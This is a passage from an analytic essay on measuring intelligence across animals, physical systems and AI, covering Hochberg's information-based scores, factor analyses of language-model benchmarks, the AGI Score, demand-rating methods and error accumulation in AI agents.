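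This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers judge other animals by human standards. A ferret's failure with tools would count against it only if tool use belonged to its niche. Hochberg goes further and calls comparisons across the tree of life "largely meaningless" unless researchers consider environments, niches and common ancestry. But this makes it harder to put all systems on one scale. A ferret and a chess program may have no goals in common, even if both are measured in bits.

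A proxy is any support from outside the system, such as a tool, a teacher, a culture or an AI model. Proxies can enlarge the realised niche, and they can take over planning or solving. A calculator helps with solving, while an examiner who splits a complex problem into parts does the planning. Hochberg cites a 2017 experiment by John Duncan and colleagues in which splitting up the problem in this way made people of differing ability perform equally well. If that is right, much of the original difference between them came from dividing up the problem rather than solving its parts.

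### Scores for solving and planning

Hochberg pictures a system reaching a goal by a route through subgoals. Each subgoal offers some information, only part of which is useful for the goal. For example, if a map holds 20 bits of information and a quarter of them are relevant to the journey, it offers 5 useful bits.

In simpler notation than his, let $a_n$ be the useful bits available at subgoal $n$ on the agent's route, and $u_n$ the useful bits that the agent gains there. Let $b_m$ be the useful bits available at subgoal $m$ on the best route. The solving score in the April 2025 preprint is the average share gained over the agent's $N$ subgoals:

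$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{u_n}{a_n}$$

The planning score compares what the agent's route offers with what the best route offers:

$$A=\frac{\sum_n a_n}{\sum_m b_m}$$

A longer version covers planning at two levels. For example, a chess player chooses a strategy for the opening, the middle game and the endgame, and then chooses moves within each.

The simple average gives every subgoal equal weight, however much useful information is available from it. Suppose 9 useful bits are available from one subgoal and 1 from another, and an agent gains 5 from the first and 1 from the second. Its solving score is 0.78, although it has gained only 6 of the 10 bits. A second version of the score can avoid this by weighting each subgoal by its contribution $R_n$ to the goal.

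To combine solving with planning, Hochberg replaces $R_n$ with the planning score for that subgoal, which is its share of the best route's useful information. The $a_n$ then cancels:

$$I=\sum_n\frac{a_n}{\sum_m b_m}\cdot\frac{u_n}{a_n}=\frac{\sum_n u_n}{\sum_m b_m}$$

The composite score is therefore the useful bits gained, divided by the useful bits on the best route.

The preprint contains an error in the step before this result. Hochberg multiplies the planning score for the whole route by the sum of the shares gained, which gives his final formula only with a single subgoal. With two subgoals of 5 useful bits each on the best route, an agent that gains 3 bits at each would score $1\times(0.6+0.6)=1.2$, although it gained only 60% of the information. Weighting each subgoal separately, as the surrounding text describes, gives the correct 0.6, so the error doesn't affect the final formula.

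It also fits the later article. In its abstract, Hochberg still centres the indicators on solving and planning, and expresses intelligence in units of information relative to the goal's complexity, its difficulty or a reference such as a benchmark. The preprint has a formula for each of these three relative measures.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the best route to a goal holds 10 useful bits. Agent A takes a route that holds 8 and extracts 6 of them. Agent B takes the best route and also extracts 6. For simplicity, treat each route as a single subgoal.

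| Agent | Useful bits on its route | Bits gained | Planning | Solving | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

B planned better and A solved better, but the composite score doesn't show either difference. Hochberg notes that the planning term drops out of the formula, but says that planning is still implicit in the choice of subgoals. Planning does affect the agent's score in this way, but one can't tell from the score how well the agent planned.

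The hidden difference matters for improving the agents and predicting what they will do next. If A were given the best route and still extracted 75% of the useful information, A would gain 7.5 bits and its composite would rise to 0.75. The same help would not improve B's result, because B already has the best route.

The formula in the 2024 *A Theory of Intelligences* did separate them. There the composite was

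$$I=S(\alpha+\beta A),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights that set how far the score depends on planning. With both at 0.5, A scores 0.675 and B scores 0.6. The drawback is that someone has to choose the weights. Hochberg has always acknowledged this problem, and asks which is better, an efficient strategy that gives the wrong answer or an inefficient one that gives the right answer. A multiple-choice test rewards the right answer, even if it was a guess, while an examiner who reads the working may prefer the efficient strategy.

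The 2025 composite removes the weights by counting only information gained. The simplest fix is to report solving and planning separately and use the composite as a summary. Hochberg allows for this, since he says solving and planning can each serve as a separate assessment.

### How the difficulty index penalises ability

The composite has another limitation, which is that it takes no account of how hard the goal is for the agent. Hochberg defines difficulty as the complexity $C$ of the goal divided by the agent's expected ability $Q$ at goals of that kind, and multiplies the composite by it:

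$$\hat I=\frac{C}{Q}\,I$$

His main definition of complexity is the useful information on the best route, $\sum_m b_m$. This is also the denominator of $I$, so it cancels:

$$\hat I=\frac{\sum_n u_n}{Q}$$

The difficulty-adjusted score is the number of bits gained divided by expected ability. If two agents each gain 6 bits, and testers expected 4 bits from one and 8 from the other, their scores are 1.5 and 0.75, so the agent expected to do better scores lower for the same result. The goal's complexity no longer affects the score. With equal expected ability, gaining 6 bits towards a 10-bit goal scores the same as gaining 6 bits towards a 1,000-bit goal.

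Hochberg penalises ability at least partly on purpose. In 2023 he compared a magician who has practised a trick hundreds of times with a spectator who must improvise it on stage. If both succeed, he thinks the spectator is arguably more intelligent, because the magician is only following a recipe. His difficulty index that year subtracted expected ability from complexity, so an agent with more than enough ability for a goal scored zero however well it did.

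$Q$ does not distinguish the magician's practice from an ability to work things out. A spectator known to be good at improvising also has a high $Q$, and loses credit just as the magician does. Chollet tried to separate knowledge from learning strategies, but Hochberg's single term for expected ability includes both.

Accurate expectations also make the index uninformative. If $Q$ is the number of bits an agent gains on average, the agent's average score is 1, whether it is a crow, a person or a wall-following robot. The index would then measure only how far a particular performance was above or below the agent's average.

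The ratio of performance to expected ability can still be useful. Hochberg suggests using it to track the effects of training or experience, for instance by comparing successive versions of a language model. He also allows a tester to replace $Q$ with a common benchmark. Every agent's bits are then divided by the same number, so the abler agent is not penalized, but the ranking is the same as if the tester had only counted bits gained.

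The result also depends on how the tester defines complexity. Hochberg also suggests defining it as the useful information on the agent's own route. With this definition and equal expected ability, A scores $8\times0.6/Q=4.8/Q$ and B scores $6/Q$, so they no longer tie and B, the better planner, scores higher. Anyone comparing two published scores would need to know which definition each tester used.

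There is a similar difficulty in his formula for evolution. Hochberg proposes that the average level of a trait in a population changes in proportion to

$$p\,\frac{\hat I_{\text{mutant}}-\hat I_{\text{mean}}}{\hat I_{\text{mean}}}$$

where $p$ is the task's contribution to fitness. Suppose most animals gain 6 bits at a foraging task, as expected of them, and an abler mutant gains 9. If the mutant's expected ability is also 9, both scores are 1 and the formula predicts no change, although the mutant is finding more food. If both scores use the population's expected ability of 6, the mutant scores 1.5 and the trait should spread. The formula therefore makes sense only with a shared $Q$.

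Proxies can increase the information that an agent gains, but they also make the goal less difficult, so Hochberg adds their help to the denominator of the index. An agent that is expected to gain 6 bits and does so alone scores 1. If it gains 9 bits with a tool that adds 2 to the denominator, its score rises to $9/8$, or 1.125. If the tool adds 6 instead, the score falls to $9/12$, or 0.75. This is a reasonable way to keep outside help from counting as the agent's own intelligence, if the tester can estimate how much the tool helped.

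### No formula for generic abilities

None of these formulas has a term for reasoning, memory or any other generic ability. Hochberg first writes the information gained at a subgoal with a pair of braces after it, to show that it depends on the agent's abilities and surroundings, then drops the braces to shorten the notation. He says he is describing outcomes, not the processes behind them, and his priorities for future work include finding out how generic abilities map onto solving and planning.

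Hochberg's measures therefore capture only goal-applied ability. Generic abilities affect scores only as causes of goal-applied ability, much as they do for Legg and Hutter. Two systems that gain the same information on the same route get the same score, even if one reasons its way to the goal and the other follows a wall.

Error correction shows why generic abilities are hard to link to goal abilities. It helps a person solve problems when they catch a mistake in their arithmetic, and it helps them plan when they realise they have taken the wrong road and turn back. It contributes to both their solving and planning scores, but how much it contributes to each may depend on the goal.

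Experiments could test Hochberg's expectation that planning needs more working memory than solving. If he is right, giving people something extra to remember during a task should lower their planning scores more than their solving scores. The task would need known routes and a known amount of useful information at each step, as some puzzles and computer games have. He warns that his indices will not be practical to estimate for most biological systems.

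### Crystals as minimal intelligence

Crystals are at the bottom of the hierarchy. When a disordered liquid or solution forms a regular lattice, the positions of its atoms become less uncertain. Hochberg treats the atoms as the information and the forces between them as the processors, and calls this kind of local reduction in uncertainty a "most bare-bones instantiation of intelligence".

He also says that natural physical systems do not make goals, choose among paths, or check and correct errors towards goals. In the table he tentatively credits them with some basic abilities, but in the text he denies that they have "abilities" as such and says only that they are "able to react". These statements are hard to reconcile with a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They make sense only if physical systems have a weaker definition, under which any gain in information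 counts as intelligence.

Crystal growth does not clearly meet Hochberg's 2025 definition of a system either. He defined a system as an entity, out of equilibrium, that uses external energy to maintain or lower the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of itself or of something else. A growing crystal is out of equilibrium with the solution around it, and the energy stored in that solution could count as external. But crystals usually give off heat as they form, so it is hard to argue that they use energy to create order. A finished crystal needs no energy to keep its order, so the diamonds that Hochberg gave as an example in 2023 fail the later definition. A hurricane fits the definition much better, because it draws heat from the sea and falls apart without that heat.

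Even if a growing crystal counts as a system, Hochberg's formulas give it conflicting scores. Suppose an observer names a perfect lattice as the crystal's goal. Hochberg says that simple crystals may have only one path from disorder to order, in which case the path taken is also the best path and the planning score is 1. If the lattice comes out perfect, the solving score is also 1. The crystal then has the highest possible composite score, well above those of agents A and B.

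Later in the preprint, Hochberg offers another measure of goal-useful information, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the system reaches the result by the path it took. A crystal with only one possible path has $p=1$ and scores 0.

He then argues that information has value only relative to a reference, and gives a third measure:

$$I=\log_2P_1-\log_2P_0$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability for the system and $P_0$ the probability for a reference, such as random noise. Freezing a gram of water lowers its entropy by about $1.3\times10^{23}$ bits. The crystal's score against a baseline of randomly placed molecules would be about the same, which is more information than any chess player could gain in a lifetime.

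The formulas give different results because they depend on which information counts as useful, and that depends on a goal. A crow needs food, so a researcher has some reason to count information about food as useful. A crystal has no need that would make its lattice the goal, so the researcher has to choose a goal for it.

A definition that drops the goal and counts every fall in uncertainty excludes very little. James's iron filings would qualify when they line up in a magnetic field. Crystals even reduce their own defects, because a badly placed atom is held more weakly than a well placed one and is more likely to come loose. Nothing in the crystal detects a departure from a reference state, as the metal strip in a thermostat does, so this process only resembles error correction. Crystals may well have helped make life possible, as some of the work Hochberg cites suggests, but contributing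 to the origin of intelligent systems does not make them intelligent.

### How new the distinction is

Hochberg is partly right to claim uniqueness. Carroll's strata run from narrow abilities to general ability, with no separate class of abilities applied to goals. But others had drawn the distinction long before Hochberg. Boring's analogy with power and machines relies on it, and so does Macphail's separation of intellect from success at foraging. Chollet, whose hierarchy Hochberg lists among earlier ones, drew a similar line between skill and learning.

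Hochberg can fairly claim the narrower contribution of putting generic and goal-applied abilities into one scheme, arranging them in levels, and proposing which kinds of system have them, from physical systems to people. He also divided goal-applied ability in an unusual way, into solving, where a system deals with one subgoal, and planning, where it chooses among several. He allows for reactions in both, whereas the AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a design with one mode for reacting and another for planning.

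This division is the most useful part of the framework, because failures of solving and planning need different fixes. A robot may fail because it picks the right door but can't turn the handle, in which case it needs a better grip, or because it opens the wrong door, in which case it needs a better plan. Most tests that researchers have given to crows, people and AI models show only whether the system succeeded.

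The framework also sensibly gives no credit for a lucky guess, because an agent that reaches its goal this way has gained no useful information en route. To apply this rule, a tester needs to know more than the result, but Hochberg admits that a system's inner workings are often hidden.

The comparison with a reference is probably the easiest of his formulas to use now. The robots in the chicks' box made 22 correct choices out of 24, so they would score $\log_2(22/24)-\log_2(1/2)$, or about 0.87 bits per choice. A perfect chooser would score 1 bit, a random one 0, and one that did worse than chance less than 0. The score depends on the baseline, as Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency does, but the baseline here is easy to justify because half the compartments lead to the goal.

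## Human ability hierarchies applied to language models, since 2023

Carroll's method of finding abilities needs many test-takers and many tests. Both now exist for language models, because developers and outside testers run new models on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions with marked answers). Since 2023, researchers have analysed the scores much as Carroll analysed people's, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

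### Factor analyses of models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting the next word). The factors fitted the data poorly, and 29 models are very few for estimating the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. However, a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples produced much the same groups.

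In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) kept 591 of 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and analysed their scores on 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores.

They had also expected four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to appear beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. The model with these four abilities failed because it produced negative variances for some of them, which is impossible. The data supported only one narrower factor, which combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

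One of the tests, HellaSwag, helps explain the failure. The model must choose which of four sentences best continues a short description. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, but its scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues had classed the same benchmark as domain knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests by their descriptions, which are a poor guide to what a test measures in a machine.

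Newer studies have mostly confirmed the general factor.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors, 82% of the variance in all |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor 66%, plus one narrower factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% |
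| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) | The WILD dataset | First component almost 70%, with up to three worth keeping |
| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component 90% |

The percentages come from different methods, and principal components give somewhat higher figures than a factor model does. Still, the percentages are all well above the roughly 40% typical of people. Many leaderboards assume that each benchmark measures a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this assumption naive, and these results support that criticism.

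Part of the difference from people probably comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac's tests were all verbal or mathematical, and tests that resemble each other correlate more strongly. The tests were also very reliable, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63, but still higher than in people.

Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor has started to break up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. (Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer.) With only four models, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance by chance, even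 if the four tests were completely unrelated. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm the change.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the general factor had masked specialised abilities, but most of the negative correlation follows arithmetically from the subtraction. The five benchmarks load almost equally on the first component, so a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −1/4. However, competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so these pairs are better candidates for abilities narrower than the general factor.

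### Shared ability or shared cause

Language models trained with more computing power, or compute, tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose that twenty abilities each improve with compute but have nothing else in common. Scores would still correlate positively across models, because models with more compute would score higher on all twenty. A factor analysis would then find a strong general factor that reflected only differences in compute.

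If researchers know how much compute each model used, they can estimate what the correlation between two tests would be among models with equal compute:

$$r_{12\cdot c}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1c}r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the ordinary correlation between the tests, and $r_{1c}$ and $r_{2c}$ are their correlations with compute. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. For two tests with that correlation, the corrected value is 0.25 if each correlates with compute at 0.8, and 0.64 if each correlates with it at 0.5.

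Ilić and Gignac had no figures for compute, but they found that the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Krakauer instead corrected for release date, which accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After this correction, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so the general factor does not only reflect newer models being better. It could still largely reflect size, because companies release small and large models at the same time.

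Correcting for compute can also remove too much. If more compute improves a single ability that many tests draw on, the correction would remove much of the evidence for that ability. We therefore can't use the corrected correlation to determine whether compute improves one ability or many.

Models are also less independent of each other than people in a sample usually are. Developers train them on much of the same internet text, so a subject that the internet covers well will be easy for most of them. Many models are adjusted copies of others. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, often as different sizes or versions of one design. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of the models on their list to eliminate near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names letter by letter. Two adjusted versions of one model would both pass that check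 if their names differed enough. A factor analysis counts a hundred related models as a hundred cases, but they provide much less information than a hundred models built independently.

Developers also know the benchmarks, and a company that prepares a model for all the popular ones will raise its scores on all of them together. Such preparation is a shared cause of higher scores that is distinct from general ability.

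Krakauer suggests checking whether benchmarks stay grouped from one generation of models to the next, as they should if the groups reflect how the models work. After Krakauer removed the general component, the correlations for four of six pairs of benchmarks had the same sign in both generations, one of eight models and one of seven. This is weak evidence of stable groups, because at least four of six signs would match about a third of the time if they were coin tosses, and removing the component makes matches more likely by pushing most of the correlations below zero. On a set of five benchmarks, the correlation between competition mathematics and advanced science fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

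Experiments would be more convincing, and they are much easier to do on models than on people. Researchers could train a copy of a model further on mathematics alone and see whether it also got better at legal reasoning or planning a journey. Training on one test should help with the others if they share an ability, but not if they share only a cause, such as compute. Researchers could also disable small parts of a network and see whether scores on many tests fall together, as neurologists have done with brain damage. Neither experiment needs a large sample of models.

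Burnell and colleagues report a result that partly resembles such an experiment. Some of the models they studied had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). It would be odd for the same training to push these abilities in opposite directions if both depended on one general ability. However, this is only a correlation, since the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways.

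For now, the general factor is a safe summary. A model that does well on most benchmarks will probably do well on a new one that resembles them. The research group Epoch AI publishes a single capability score for each leading model. Scores rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These scores are useful for following progress, but they don't show what either model can do.

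### A Definition of AGI

Unlike Gignac and Szodorai, most people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a level of ability, usually a human one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that level and generality are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, combine the two. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they take ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and give each 10% of an "AGI Score". (Kevin McGrew, who created that model, is one of the co-authors.) Their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were:

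| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
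| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and drawing images, mental rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

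Each domain divides into narrower abilities with their own weights. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning consist of 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Its 4 points for working memory are 2 out of 2 for text, 0 out of 2 for sound, 1 out of 4 for images, and 1 out of 2 for combining the senses. Adding the ten domains gives

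$$9+10+10+7+4+0+4+4+6+3=57$$

Visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve sounds or images make up 28 of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 0 of these 28 points and GPT-5 scored 12, which accounts for 12 of the 30 points between their totals. On the other 72 points, GPT-4 scored 37.5% and GPT-5 scored 62.5%. A well-educated person who had been blind from birth would also lose points, though few people would call that person less intelligent.

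Hendrycks and colleagues left physical abilities out of their AGI Score because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in McGrew's model, and six physical or sensory ones are missing from the AGI Score. The score therefore excludes smell and touch but includes sight and hearing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also builds a generality score from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but gives half the weight to a single sensory and motor domain. Both scores are presented as based on the same theory of human abilities, so the theory evidently doesn't determine the weights.

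The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the score a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but thinks it still treats intelligence as "a flat checklist". An AI that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points even if it could remember nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strong domains make up for failed ones. At the opposite extreme, a geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero because neither had any long-term memory storage, and the score would not show the thirty-point gain between them.

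Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. But adding up the scores fits badly with their own account of intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, whereas in a sum, a weak part lowers the total only by the points it misses.

A more basic problem is that the ten domains come from correlations among people, and the factor analyses give little reason to think that models' abilities divide in the same way. Comparing a model with a person also requires measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in both, and nobody has established this for the AGI Score. A question that requires reasoning from a student may require only recall from a model trained on thousands like it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording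 questions to catch this, which is sensible but deals only with the most literal recall. They also acknowledge that many tasks need several abilities at once. Recognising a picture takes knowledge as well as sight, so a failure in one domain may come from a weakness in another.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "capability contortions", in which a model uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, a model may reread a very long record of everything so far instead of storing what it learns. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks. Whether a workaround should lower the score even when it succeeds depends on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter judge only results, so for them rereading is as good as remembering if the agent does equally well. The AGI Score defines intelligence by generic abilities, so it matters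 which ability the model used. People also make up for poor memory with diaries and shopping lists, but a psychologist testing someone's memory would not allow these aids.

Later scores are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from their paper. Scoring is hard to automate because the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. People have to judge whether a system can do each task, so different graders may reach different totals.

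The published figures are certainly out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unstated rules of almost all the games in ARC-AGI-3. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that closing the remaining gap would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and later said that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

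People have also announced AGI without using a score. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no definition when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the many tests researchers have proposed, and found that nobody had evaluated it on some of them and that no test is generally accepted. Ben Goertzel, whom Musser interviewed, doubts that the human level deserves so much attention, calling it "an arbitrary point".

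### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the questions instead of the test-takers. They wrote rubrics that each describe low, medium and high demands on one ability. They then applied every rubric to every question in a collection of common benchmarks, giving each question a profile of demands. For example, a question may need a lot of knowledge but hardly any reasoning. They call the annotated questions the ADeLe battery, short for "annotated demand levels".

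The tester then works out the model's own profile from which questions it gets right. The figures below are invented. For the first row, the questions must demand little knowledge, or failures of knowledge would look like failures of reasoning. For the same reason, the questions for the second row must demand little reasoning.

| Level of demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by demand for reasoning | 98% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 15% |
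| Correct answers, by demand for knowledge | 97% | 85% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

If the tester defines an ability level as the demand at which a model succeeds half the time, this model has level 4 for reasoning and level 3 for knowledge. The calculation uses no other model's results, so adding a stronger model to the comparison or removing a weak one would not change the profile. The same method would work even for the last survivor in Kovacs and Conway's meteor strike scenario, with no one left to compare against.

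Neither the AGI Score nor demand ratings need a population of models, but the AGI Score puts each task in one domain, while demand ratings let a question count towards several abilities. Demand ratings also show what a benchmark measures. If every question on a supposed reasoning test needs level 5 knowledge, a low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Rating the demands of HellaSwag's questions would have been a better way to classify it than reading its description.

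Demand profiles also give testable predictions. The model in the table should usually get a question wrong if the question needs level 2 reasoning and level 5 knowledge, and usually get it right if the question needs level 3 reasoning and level 1 knowledge. An overall benchmark average would predict the same chance of success on both. Zhou and colleagues use the demand levels, plus a rating of how hard a question is to guess, to predict a model's success on individual unseen questions, including ones from new benchmarks, and report high predictive power.

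A demand profile roughly measures how much reasoning or knowledge a task requires, so it provides the link between generic abilities and success at goals that Hochberg's formulas lacked. The method's weakness is that it assumes a task demands the same thing of every test-taker. A problem rated at level 5 for reasoning may need no reasoning from a model that has memorised the answer, and Block's lookup table would get an excellent reasoning profile. Testing the method's predictions on new questions with the same ratings is a partial check, because a model that relies on memory should do worse than predicted.

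The method's choice of abilities is still partly human-centred. A model's level no longer depends on how people's scores are distributed or on which other models the researchers tested. But Zhou and colleagues state that they want capabilities "meaningful for humans", and the rubrics describe demands in terms that people understand. A pocket calculator would look as odd on these scales as it did on a scale of human difficulty, because it excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

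Familiar abilities are the right ones to measure when deciding whether to trust a language model with a tax return, but they are less suitable for comparing the model with a crow. The transparent cylinder test requires almost no knowledge or language, and the ability it does require, holding back a direct reach for food, would need its own scale. Researchers could add that scale, or one for telling smells apart. They would have to think of the ability first, although they might notice from repeated wrong predictions that one was missing.

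## Reasoning, error correction and finished tasks in AI agents, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or moving a robot's arm, and uses the result to choose the next one. A benchmark question usually needs one answer, but a useful job can need thousands of actions, and one bad action may spoil the rest. Testing agents on such jobs therefore shows how well general abilities such as reasoning and error correction help them finish tasks.

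### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$. If a single mistake ruins the task, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the agent completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100}=0.37$$

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the agent succeeds about 90% of the time:

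$$0.999^{100}=0.90$$

The agent is no better at getting a step right the first time. Error correction makes all the difference.

This calculation also assumes that accuracy stays the same and that checking never damages a correct step. If the agent also "corrects" 1% of its right steps into wrong ones, its accuracy per step is $0.99\times0.99+0.01\times0.9=0.9891$, and it completes 100 steps only 33% of the time, which is worse than not checking at all. At these rates, checking helps only if it makes fewer than about one in 110 correct steps wrong.

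Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round to find how long a task an agent can complete with a given chance of success $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, though it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps.

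### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models were bad at checking their own reasoning. They asked a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again, without telling it whether it had been right. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. In the first round it must have replaced at least eight correct answers with wrong ones.

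The models struggled more to detect mistakes than to repair them. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models could often repair a chain of reasoning once someone showed them where the mistake was. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction worked when models received reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player uses a third peg to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves.

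The models began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. With ten disks, which need 1,023, it came within the first 100 or so. Shojaee and colleagues took the failures as evidence of a limit on reasoning, pointing out that the models had not reached their output limit and that the mistakes came long before the end of the solution.

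The early mistakes rule out lack of room as the cause of failure, but they don't establish that the cause was poor reasoning. An agent with a 1 in 40 chance of error on each move makes its first mistake at move 40 on average, however long the puzzle is. It would complete all 255 moves without a mistake less than 1% of the time, even if it understood the puzzle perfectly.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) described a simple way round the problem, which was to request a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of the full list of 32,767 moves. Several of the same models succeeded with very high accuracy. The test was only preliminary, and the models may have been reciting a stored answer, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. The reply also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to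 work out, while some puzzles with much shorter solutions offer many more choices at each move.

Some versions of River Crossing, another of the original puzzles, had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) left these out, and the models solved very large versions of the puzzle. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. Neither side was entirely right, and results from the Tower of Hanoi alone could not show whether the models reasoned badly or made mistakes carrying out the steps.

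### When a failure shows a missing ability

The dispute is another case of the gap between competence and performance, which Firestone (2020) discussed for image recognition in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. To remove superficial obstacles, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each. For example, an image classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a picture looks like coloured static. When experimenters asked people to guess which label a machine had given to such a picture, they often guessed correctly.

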